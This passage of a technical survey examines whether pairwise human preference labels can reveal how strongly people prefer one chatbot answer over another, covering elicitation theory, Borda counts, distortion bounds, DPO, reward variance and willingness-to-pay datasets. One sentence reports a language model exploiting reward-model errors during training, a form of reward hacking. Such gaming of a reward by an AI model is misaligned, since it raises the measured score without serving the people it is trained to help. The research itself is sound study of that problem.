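Elicitation theory makes this limit exact. In *Eliciting Properties of Probability Distributions* (2008), Nicolas Lambert, David Pennock and Yoav Shoham asked which properties of a probability distribution have a scoring rule that makes the true value the best report. (This is a different Lambert from the author of the RLHF book.) A property assigns a value to every distribution, as the mean and the variance do. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) says that a loss elicits a property if, for every distribution,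 only the property's true value minimizes the expected loss. Squared error elicits the mean. According to *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties* (2025), the zero-one loss, which is one for a wrong guess and zero for a right one, elicits the most likely outcome.

No loss elicits the variance in this way. When two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, any mixture of them must have that value too. A coin that always lands heads has zero variance, and so does a coin that always lands tails, but if you pick one of the two at random and toss it, the result varies.

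The variance can still be recovered indirectly. A proper scoring rule can elicit the whole distribution, and *Multi-Observation Elicitation* (2017) points out that any property can then be computed from it. This doesn't work for preference strength, because the whole distribution of a yes-or-no label is described by a single number, the choice probability p. Anything a loss can recover from these labels, directly or indirectly, is therefore a function of p. The spelling fix and the medical correction both have a p of 99% but differ in preference strength, so preference strength is not a function of p.

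Changing the loss only changes which function of p the developer gets. When p is 99%, the pairwise loss gives a gap of 4.6, a loss built on Thurstone's bell curve gives 2.3, and squared error against labels of +1 and −1 gives 0.98. Each loss gives the same gap for both corrections. A developer could give medical prompts more weight in the loss, but that weight would come from the developer's judgment, not the labels.

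### Raters with different values

Suppose 70% of raters choose A and 30% choose B. Every rater might lean toward A and choose it seven times in ten. Or 70% might always choose A and 30% always choose B. Or 40% might firmly prefer A while the rest have no preference and pick at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot distinguish these cases, however many a developer collects. Yet the right response is to average out the noise in the first case, perhaps to give different users different answers in the second, and to ask for more detail in the third.

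Asking the same rater twice helps distinguish inconsistency within raters from lasting disagreement between them. If every rater chooses A seven times in ten, a rater contradicts herself 42% of the time, which is also how often two different raters disagree. If some raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, no rater contradicts herself. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between the two disagreement rates measures persistent disagreement, and that adding a "no preference" button reveals ties. They checked this only on synthetic data built to match the theory. Even with both additions, the choices don't show how strongly a rater who always chooses A prefers it.

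#### Average value

When people disagree, a developer may want the answer with the highest average value. Comparisons can fail to identify it, even with only two answers and the same spread of error for everyone. Suppose everyone in one population values answers A and B equally, so A wins half the time. In another population, 40% of people value A 5 units more than B, and 60% value B about 1.6 units more than A. If each person chooses by a personal Bradley-Terry formula, A again wins half the time, but its average value is about one unit higher than B's.

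This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens at both ends. A person with a gap of 5 already chooses A more than 99% of the time, so a gap of 50 would add almost nothing to A's share. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the same problem arises with any curve that is not a straight line.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a more realistic example. A company trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions, and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose these customers make up 80% of the total and each lose 1 unit of value when an answer mentions the grant, while the other 20% each gain 20. Mentioning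 the grant raises average value by 3.2 units, but the reward model learns to score answers that leave it out 1.4 higher.

#### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats each of the others. With more than two answers, this ranking can differ from the majority preference on a given pair. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each answer any reward.

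The proof uses the fact that, at the minimum of the pairwise loss, each answer's predicted wins against all its rivals add up to its actual wins, as in the three-answer example of the previous section. An answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted chance against every rival, so it has more predicted wins in total and therefore more actual wins. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind the proof to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who all assumed that the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The newer result holds without that assumption.

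The Borda count, which ranks answers by how often they win pairwise comparisons, can favor a different answer from both the majority and the average value. Suppose 60% of raters value answers A, B and C at 10, 5 and 0, the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1, and everyone always picks the answer they value more. If each pair is compared equally often, B ranks first because it wins 70% of its comparisons, while A wins 60%. Yet 60% of raters prefer A to B, and A's average value is 6, compared with 3.8 for B.

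| Answer | Value to 60% of raters | Value to 40% of raters | Average value | Borda count | Learned reward (A set to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 0 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 3.8 | 70% | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% | −1.2 |

A has the highest average value and beats each rival 60% to 40%. But everyone prefers B to C, and these easy wins give B the highest reward. The reward model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when it actually loses 60% of the time. If C were not in the data, A would have come first. Halpern and colleagues describe a related weakness, that adding near-copies of an answer can change the rewards of other answers. This matters because language models often produce many paraphrases of one answer.

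The Borda count responds to preference strength in a limited way. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it replaces each rater's value for an answer with the answer's percentile in that rater's own ranking of all the answers, then averages the percentiles. A rater who puts A far above B, with many answers in between, therefore counts for more than one who puts A just above B. But percentiles stop at 0 and 100, so an answer that a rater finds slightly worse than all the others gets the same percentile as one that would kill her. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that muting extreme values is sometimes desirable, since letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide everything would be dangerous.

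#### How much value the votes can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how bad the result can be. In their model, each user values each option between 0 and 1 and chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula that multiplies differences in value by a number k, so a larger k makes choices more decisive. A developer could recover a single user's values from repeated comparisons, but usually has only a few comparisons from each of many users.

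If each user gives one comparison, every possible training method has a worst case in which the best achievable average value is at least

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

times what the method delivers. At k = 5, where a user with the largest possible difference in value chooses the better answer 99.3% of the time, this ratio is about 2.5. So for any method there is some population for which it delivers at most about 39% of the value it could have. When k is large, the worst case for ordinary RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this bound, even without a KL limit. With a limit on the distance from the starting model, it can grow exponentially with k. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback does about as well as the bound allows. It drops the single reward per answer and looks for a policy whose answers hold up in comparisons against those of any other policy. These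 are worst cases, and a typical population may lose far less.

#### Modeling the spread

A reward model can also learn a spread of possible scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose two versions of this method, which they call distributional preference learning. One predicts a mean and a standard deviation, and the other predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. They tested both on the HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, but they didn't tell the model which pairs were which. The mean-and-deviation version attributed 89% of the variation in value to the answers themselves when trained on the helpfulness half and 77% when trained on the harmlessness half. The share fell to 53% when it was trained on both halves, which showed that the combined labels followed two standards.

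This helped against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data ranked the harmful answer above a safe one on 25% of jailbreak prompts. For the version with several possible scores, the rate was 13% when the researchers ranked answers by a pessimistic estimate, the lowest 1% of the predicted distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

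However, a learned spread doesn't reveal s(x), because multiplying all the means and standard deviations on one prompt by 100 leaves the predicted choices unchanged. The method can detect that raters disagree about an answer, but not how much the choice between answers matters. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* also predicts a distribution of scores, and ties them to absolute quality by adding labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which comparisons don't provide.

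### Where reward gaps may track strength

Reward gaps are still informative. For a fixed level of error, people make fewer mistakes as the difference between two answers grows. If s(x) is roughly constant across a group of similar prompts, such as requests to explain school arithmetic, then a larger reward gap means a larger difference in value. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a related result. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer, then under mild conditions the learned rewards rank answers by their average values, even if that distribution isn't logistic.

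*From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) provides some evidence for the link. It compares the scores that a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, and a stronger one, GPT-5, gave to 480 answers. Excluding ties, the two models agreed on which of two answers was better 73.6% of the time, rising to 82.0% when GPT-5's scores differed by more than 0.3. In a separate test on matched prompts, GPT-4.1-nano gave equal scores in 12 of 14 comparisons between near-identical systems, but in only 2 of 20 where one system was deliberately unhelpful. Both judges were language models scoring answers one at a time, so this is indirect evidence about reward models trained on human choices.

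The link is also weakest for large gaps, where strength matters most, because large gaps are hard to estimate. With a value gap of 10 and an error spread of 1, a developer would need about 22,000 comparisons on average to see one dissenting vote, and a few careless clicks would make the gap look much smaller.

Sood also defends comparisons with the argument from section 1 that discarding sizes loses little because they were never trustworthy. In his data, the small model gave 61% of answers the same score, 0.85. Human ratings can be unreliable too. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) had experts judge the aesthetics of images by choosing between two and by rating single images from 1 to 5. On the same 612 pairs, agreement beyond chance was 0.37 for direct choices and 0.31 for choices implied by the ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. These findings are a reason to distrust crude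 ratings, but they don't show that reward gaps contain the missing sizes. Sood accepts that wins alone are not enough for safety thresholds or for weighing costs against benefits.

The most direct test compares learned gaps with separate judgments of strength. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. They trained one language model on the choices with DPO and another on the stated amounts, then compared each model's implied reward gaps with the stated amounts for pairs neither model had seen. The squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on amounts. This suggests that the choices did not capture what raters said about strength. But squared error penalizes a model for using the wrong units, and only one model was trained on amounts of money. A fairer test would first rescale the gaps, then check whether they rise with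 the stated amounts, separately within similar prompts and across different ones.

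## When training needs to know how much better an answer is

A reward model whose score gaps don't measure preference strength can still work for best-of-N sampling, which picks the best of several answers to one prompt and so needs only their order (section 2). Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for this job. But knowing the order isn't enough to decide whether to show a patient the best of 16 answers, since all 16 might be wrong.

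### Training near a starting model

RLHF uses the sizes as well. Its objective, from section 1, is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, build on a known solution to this problem:

new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

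where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1.

The case of two equally likely answers shows where the exponential comes from. Suppose A's reward is higher than B's by a gap g, and the trained model writes A with probability q. Apart from a constant, the objective is

q × g − β × (q × log(2q) + (1 − q) × log(2(1 − q)))

Its slope is g − β × log(q/(1 − q)), which is zero when the odds of writing A equal exp(g/β). With β = 1, the model then writes A 73% of the time if the gap g is 1, and 99.3% of the time if g is 5.

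| Reward gap | Share of A at β = 0.2 | Share of A at β = 1 | Share of A at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.3% | 73% | 55% |
| 5 | nearly 100% | 99.3% | 73% |

The difference is even larger when the better answer starts out rare. If the starting model writes A only 1% of the time and β is 1, a gap of 1 raises its share to 2.7%, and a gap of 5 raises it to 60%. Best-of-N sampling would give the same result for both gaps.

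A developer can choose to ignore the sizes of the gaps between rewards. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its percentile among the answers that the starting model would write to the same prompt. The percentiles depend only on the order of the rewards, so errors in the gaps no longer matter. Training still needs gap sizes, but they now come from the percentile formula, which puts the best answer half a unit above the median answer on every prompt, whether the prompt is about a limerick or a drug dose.

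### Two preferences that agree on every prompt

One network answers every prompt, and the KL penalty limits how far it can move in total, so a developer has to trade off gains on different prompts. This would be unnecessary if the developer could set the answer to each prompt separately. Whitfill and Slocum prove that choices between answers don't contain enough information to make these trade-offs.

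Their theorem concerns a developer's preferences over whole models. If those preferences satisfy standard axioms from decision theory, the developer ranks models by averaging the value of a model's answers to each prompt and adding up these averages over all prompts. The theorem is that no algorithm can pick the best available model for every possible preference and every set of available models if it sees only which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

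The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to prompt 1, and the second gives the better answer to prompt 2. Suppose two developers agree about which answer is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so one prefers the first model overall and the other prefers the second. If their raters follow instructions, they will produce the same dataset for both developers. The algorithm will then return the same model to both, and it will be the wrong model for one of them.

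In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one model fixes a critical medical error on one of three prompts, a gain worth 100, and the other gives slightly better answers to the remaining two, worth 0.2 each. The first model is far better overall, but the second has the higher win rate because it wins on two of the three prompts. Sood recommends using the win rate to decide between models when scores are unreliable, which would favor the second model here.

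The theorem applies to RLHF and DPO. It also applies to methods that train on the sizes of reward gaps, such as ODPO and REBEL, if those gaps come from a reward model fitted to choices.

How much better one answer is than another can matter within a single prompt too, because a language model doesn't always write the same answer. Suppose one model always writes the middling answer B, and another writes the best answer A half the time and the worst answer C the other half. If the values of A, B and C are 10, 9 and 0, the first model is better, averaging 9 to the second's 5. If the values are 10, 1 and 0, the second is better, averaging 5 to the first's 1. The answers are ranked the same way in both cases, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which model is better.

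### Harmless and harmful changes of scale

Some errors in the sizes don't change which model is best. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions always rank models the same way if and only if one can be turned into the other by multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt. The multiplication scales every model's total equally, and the constants add the same amount to every total because every model has to answer every prompt.

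Their three prompts show what goes wrong with a factor that varies:

| Change to the rewards | Gap on prompt 1 | Gap on prompt 2 | Gap on prompt 3 | Total lead of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 99.6 |
| Divide everything by 100 | 1 | −0.002 | −0.002 | 0.996 |
| Add 50 to every answer on prompt 1 | 100 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 99.6 |
| Divide prompt 1 alone by 1,000 | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 |

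The last change reverses the verdict, yet every answer that beat another on the same prompt still does.

The same rules hold for training with a KL penalty. Adding a constant to all the rewards on one prompt multiplies the unnormalized probabilities of its answers by the same factor, which Z cancels, as Rafailov and colleagues also show. Multiplying all rewards by 5 has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by 5, so a developer can undo it by tuning β. Multiplying the rewards on only one prompt by 5 gives that prompt its own β, and the model moves much further from the reference model there than on other prompts. The pairwise loss can introduce such a factor when the raters' error varies between prompts (section 3).

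Some training algorithms rescale rewards separately for each prompt on purpose. The widely used GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and, in its original form, divides their rewards by the group's standard deviation. This helps keep training stable, but it would discard most of the difference between an important prompt and a trivial one, even if the reward model had measured that difference correctly.

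### Evidence of trade-offs in training

Whitfill and Slocum argue that trade-offs between prompts happen in practice. They tracked the DPO loss on 100 validation prompts during a training run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than at the start.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks. DPO uses the pairwise loss, but its reward gap is β times the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one. Before training, every gap is therefore zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, or 0.69. A pair whose loss is higher after training has a negative gap, so training shifted the model toward the rejected answer. The 27% is therefore an ordinary error rate on held-out pairs. The corresponding accuracy of 73% is close to the 74% to 82% that Pukdee and colleagues found for reward models (section 2).

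Some of these errors may be trade-offs. Others may come from poor generalization or from debatable labels, since Whitfill and Slocum's labelers agreed only about 67% of the time in a separate check. To show a trade-off, they would have needed to train again with more weight on the failed prompts and find that the model got those right but did worse elsewhere.

A theorem described by Halpern and colleagues gives a firmer reason to expect conflicts. It applies to reward models that calculate the reward as a weighted sum of fixed features of an answer. All pairs share the same weights, so widening the reward gap for one pair also changes the gaps for others. With the pairwise loss and a broad family of alternatives, the fitted model can give one answer a higher reward even when every rater prefers the other. Differences between answers affect the fit more when they appear in many comparisons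 or change the features a lot, and neither has much to do with how strongly people care. The theorem proves only that such cases exist, and developers usually train the features along with the weights instead of keeping them fixed.

### How far the theorem reaches

The impossibility theorem matters only when the developer can't train the best model. If a developer could train any model, the one that gives the best answer to every prompt would be best under both preferences in the proof, and knowing how the answers rank would be enough to find it. The less the KL penalty and the network's capacity constrain training, the less the developer needs to know how much better one answer is than another.

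The theorem also assumes that raters always choose the better answer. Real raters make errors, and under the five premises of section 3, the frequency of those errors reveals preference strength. Whitfill and Slocum concede this in theory but object that real datasets usually have only one choice per pair. Generalization across similar pairs can partly make up for that, as section 2 explained. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a measure that correlates the sizes of learned differences with the sizes of true ones and ignores which answer won, so a model can't score well just by ranking answers correctly. It notes that, by this measure, a Bradley-Terry model can learn a significant amount about sizes from choices alone.

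A third assumption is that raters only compare answers to the same prompt. The two developers in the proof disagree about whether the gain on prompt 1 is worth more than the gain on prompt 2. Asking each of them to choose between the two gains would reveal this difference, and their choices would still be ordinal data. The theorem therefore does not rule out learning preference strength from other kinds of choice, such as comparisons across prompts or between lotteries.

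Finally, the theorem is about the worst case. It shows that every algorithm fails for at least one preference, but it doesn't establish how common such preferences are. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments, DPO still picked the model that labelers preferred 83% of the time.

### Combining several rewards

Developers often fit separate reward models for different qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and train on the sum. Multiplying all of one model's rewards by the same positive factor doesn't change how that model ranks answers, but it can change which answer has the higher sum. Suppose answer A gets 2 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and answer B gets 0 and 3. B has the higher sum, but if the developer doubles the helpfulness rewards, A does, by 4 to 3. Adding the rewards therefore requires deciding how much a unit of one is worth in units of the other, and comparisons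 on each quality separately don't determine that.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, show what happens when training adds up log-odds across qualities. For each quality, these are the log-odds that an answer beats a reference answer that is good enough on that quality. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both qualities, while another beats it 99% of the time on one and only 45% of the time on the other. The log-odds add up to 4.4 in both cases, so training on the sum treats the two answers as equally good, letting a very strong result on one quality make up for a mediocre result on the other.

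Their alternative replaces each reward with

log σ(reward − reference reward)

which is the log of the probability that the answer beats the reference. Adding these logs multiplies the probabilities. If the judgments on the two qualities are independent, the first answer is good on both with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the second with probability 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.45. With a KL weight of 1, training now favors the first by a factor of 1.8.

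The change also affects training on a single reward. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. A person might barely notice the difference, but training on raw log-odds multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by ten. Training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For harmlessness the reference was a stock refusal, and for helpfulness it was the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards on that prompt. At every strength of the KL penalty, the transformed sum gave a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness than the raw sum, as judged by other language models.

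This is good evidence that raw log-odds are a poor scale for training, but the new scale doesn't measure preference strength either. It still depends only on how often an answer wins, and it assumes that improvements matter less once an answer passes a threshold that the developer chooses.

### Reward variance and learning speed

Reward gaps affect how quickly training progresses, as well as where it ends up. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely, so if all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the model changes slowly.

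Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, which equals half the average squared gap between two answers that the current model writes to the same prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

so a variance a thousand times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for the learned reward and for the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. A second theorem, for a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for each answer, shows how little accuracy guarantees. For any starting model, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that teaches arbitrarily slowly, and a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong but teaches quickly. The latter works because it gives a high reward to one good answer.

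In their main experiment, they trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. They fitted new reward models to different mixtures of answer pairs written by Pythia and pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They also made a version of the true reward that kept its ranking of answers but compressed the gaps between their scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before measuring variance.

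| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to Pythia's answers only | 0.630 | 66% | 63% |
| Fitted to half of each | 0.555 | 64% | 76% |
| Fitted to UltraFeedback only | 0.314 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed version raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the data, the correlation between a reward model's variance and the gain in true reward was 0.83. The correlation was −0.40 for accuracy, averaged over both kinds of answers, and 0.94 for variance and accuracy combined. These figures come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation for accuracy is weak evidence about reward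 models in general.

The experiment shows that gap sizes matter, but not that training needs the correct sizes. During the first couple of passes, a fitted reward model with exaggerated gaps worked better than the true reward. With longer training, fitted models made the true reward level off sooner than training on it directly did, and it could fall as the language model exploited their errors. In another test, with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training on it raised its own reward without a corresponding rise in the true reward.

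A developer also can't fix the problem by multiplying every reward by a large number. This increases the variance but also amplifies the noise from estimating each step from a sample of answers. In preliminary tests, it didn't change the results.

*Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) looks more directly at what the size of reward gaps adds to the order of candidates, in image-generating diffusion models. Its method trains on several scored candidates per prompt. Versions that used the full scores beat a version that used only the top candidate on all five measures, and the paper credits part of this to the reward gaps. But the top-only version also discards the order of the other candidates, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the gaps from the effect of the order.

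### How much average value is at stake

Section 3 gave a lower bound from Gölz and colleagues on the average value that training can lose when raters disagree. Distortion is their term for the worst-case ratio of the best achievable value to the value that training delivers. It is at least about 2.5 when k, the decisiveness of people's choices, is 5.

The proof relies on a population whose votes can't be used to identify the best answer. Suppose 20% of users value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while 80% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. A's average value is 0.2, and every other answer's is 0.08. At k = 5, the minority chooses A over any other answer 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, so A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons. The other answers also tie with each other, so the votes don't distinguish A from them. If there are many answers,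 a training method can do no better than picking one at random, and it usually gets about 40% of the value it could have had.

The bound gets worse as people choose more decisively, rising from near 1 when k is close to zero to about 10 at k = 20. When choices are very noisy, the Bradley-Terry curve is almost straight over the range that matters, so a person who cares twice as much shifts the vote about twice as much.

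In an example from Gölz and colleagues, users pick their least favorite answer over their favorite 1% of the time. k is then about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34, which they call quite reasonable for a worst case. Nash learning achieves this bound. Without a KL limit, RLHF's distortion is at most the bound squared, or about 5.5 here.

With a KL limit, RLHF can do much worse, and a small example adapted from their proof shows why. There are three answers, and k is again 5:

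| Answer | Value to 97% of users | Value to 3% of users | Average value | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.19 | 3.2% |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.03 | 3.6% |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | – |

A beats B in 71% of direct comparisons. But if C appears in the data hundreds of times as often as the others, nearly all of what the reward model learns about A and B comes from their losses to C. B loses to C slightly less often than A does, so B gets the higher reward. This matters only if training can't move the model to C, for example because the starting model almost never writes C and the KL limit lets it shift freely only between A and B. RLHF then moves the model toward B and achieves less than a sixth of the value of A. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the compared answers come from the starting model itself, which is closer to common practice.

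The results also apply to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which rank language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes. For large k, the top model could be about k times less useful on average than another model on the list. The ranking also depends on which pairs of models are compared most often, and the Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

A developer may care about fairness as well as average value. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with an answer worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about fairness would prefer the first. One comparison per rater can't guide that choice because, as section 3 explains, indifference and an even split between strong views produce the same votes. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on how values vary between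 people, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then optimize for either average value or fairness.

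## Ways to measure preference strength

If choices don't show how much better one answer is than another, a developer can ask raters directly. Whitfill and Slocum, whose impossibility theorem appears in section 4, asked raters to put a price on the difference.

### Willingness to pay

The raters picked the better of two answers, then typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Economists call this amount willingness to pay.

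The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, has more than 25,000 such judgments on answers from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH data. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, did the work for about $15 an hour. They roughly estimated that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing. One pair with a high value, 6.34, came from a prompt about common data structures, and the worse answer was only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In a pair valued at 0.13, both answers explained "nuclear family" and the preferred one was slightly more formal.

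Whitfill and Slocum replace the pairwise loss with a squared error, where w is the stated amount:

loss = (r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)²

Squared error elicits the mean (section 3), so the best reward gap is the average amount raters state. If they would pay 10 cents to fix a spelling error and $50 to correct dangerous medical advice, the gaps are 0.1 and 50, even if both corrections win almost every comparison. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough data, a reward model trained this way identifies the best available model for any preference that fits their axioms. The proof assumes the stated amounts equal the true differences in value.

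They offer two pieces of evidence that the amounts contain information missing from choices. One is the 56% lower error on held-out amounts that section 3 examined. The other is that the distribution of amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve, which they count against Bradley-Terry. But the formula requires a logistic distribution only for raters' errors. The amounts come from thousands of different pairs, so their distribution also depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

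#### Three experiments

Whitfill and Slocum then compared DPO with CDPO, their version trained on amounts. In the first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, and training could only change the mix of the two models. Labelers gave a choice and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. CDPO favored the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%. The last two figures add up to more than 100% because either pick counted as right when the labeler had no overall preference.

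With only three prompts, DPO in effect picks the model that wins more of them, and CDPO picks the one with the larger total of stated amounts. The experiment therefore shows that people's stated amounts predict their overall preference better than a count of wins does. The advantage may be inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

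The second experiment used simulated raters. An existing reward model, trained further on CardinalPrefs, scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. CDPO learned from the difference between the two scores, while DPO learned only from which score was higher. Starting from a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, CDPO reached a 50% higher average reward than DPO, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. Its advantage was largest on pairs with large score differences. However, the labels had no noise, and the reward model that produced them also graded the results. The experiment therefore shows how useful exact preference strengths would be, but doesn't test human estimates of them.

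The third experiment repeated the training on the human amounts:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks held-out pairs as the rater did | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
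| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better where more was at stake and worse on style, as one would expect if training had shifted toward important pairs. But both methods ranked held-out pairs little better than chance, and both lost more than 94% of their Arena-Hard comparisons. The results also depended heavily on β. At β = 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both fell to 34%. Whitfill and Slocum report no error bars for this experiment, which is much weaker evidence than the first.

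#### What the amounts mean

Treating dollars as units of value assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone. In the Pell Grant example from section 3, mentioning the grant lowers value by 1 unit for each of the wealthier 80% of customers and raises it by 20 units for each of the other 20%. Suppose a dollar is worth 1 unit to the wealthier customers and 10 units to the others. The wealthier customers would then pay up to $1 each to leave the grant out, and the others up to $2 each to include it. Averaged over all customers, these payments favor leaving it out by 40 cents, although including it raises average value by 3.2 units.

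Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth, but also any real differences in how much labelers care. Each training pair had only one labeler, so if one labeler received most of the dangerous medical answers, the division would shrink the amounts that ought to be large. Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's preferences as the target, which avoids the question of how to weigh different people's preferences. But a healthy labeler asked what she would pay for better advice about a rare disease may not give the answer the developer needs.

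The labelers also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis as showing that what people say they would pay is not very different from what they actually pay. Uniform exaggeration would be harmless, for the reason given in section 4, but exaggeration that varies by topic would be a problem, for example if people overstate what they would pay for safety but not for style. The dataset also combines amounts of money with labels from a variant in which labelers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

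### Ratings and stated margins

A more familiar method is to ask annotators to rate each answer, usually from 1 to 5. A developer can then train the reward model by regression, minimizing the squared error between its reward and the rating. A fair comparison with the pairwise loss requires ratings and choices for the same answers. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) collected both in 2024 for *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated two answers to each prompt, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both answers.

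Annotators' stated preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. The comparisons still added detail, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same rating.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Two of the losses use the stated strength m, which is 1 for slightly better, 2 for better and 3 for much better:

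margin loss = −log σ(reward gap − m)

scaled loss = −m × log σ(reward gap)

The margin loss, which Meta's Llama 2 team introduced, requires a wider gap between the two responses' rewards when the stated preference is stronger. The scaled loss weights a strong preference as if it appeared several times in the data.

| Training | Data used | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise loss | Choices | 91.5% |
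| Margin loss | Choices with strength | 91.5% |
| Scaled loss | Choices with strength | 92.7% |
| Regression | Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Regression, then scaled loss | Both | 93.7% |

A final step that extrapolated the change from the regression model to the combined one raised accuracy to 94.1%, the highest of more than 140 reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than whether training uses all the information in the data. Using preference strength improved the order of the rewards, but RewardBench only checks which answer gets the higher reward and doesn't measure whether the gaps are the right size. When Wang and colleagues applied the three pairwise losses to DPO, the resulting chatbots scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a difference far smaller than the margin of error.

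#### What each loss recovers

The formulas show how differently these methods treat the sizes. Suppose that both the spelling fix and the medical correction win 99% of the time. Every rater marks the winner as slightly better in the first case and much better in the second, and the dissenting 1% use the same grade for the other answer. With unlimited data, the best reward gaps are:

| Loss | Spelling fix (grade 1) | Medical correction (grade 3) |
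|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Scaled | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Margin | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Squared error on the grade | 0.98 | 2.94 |

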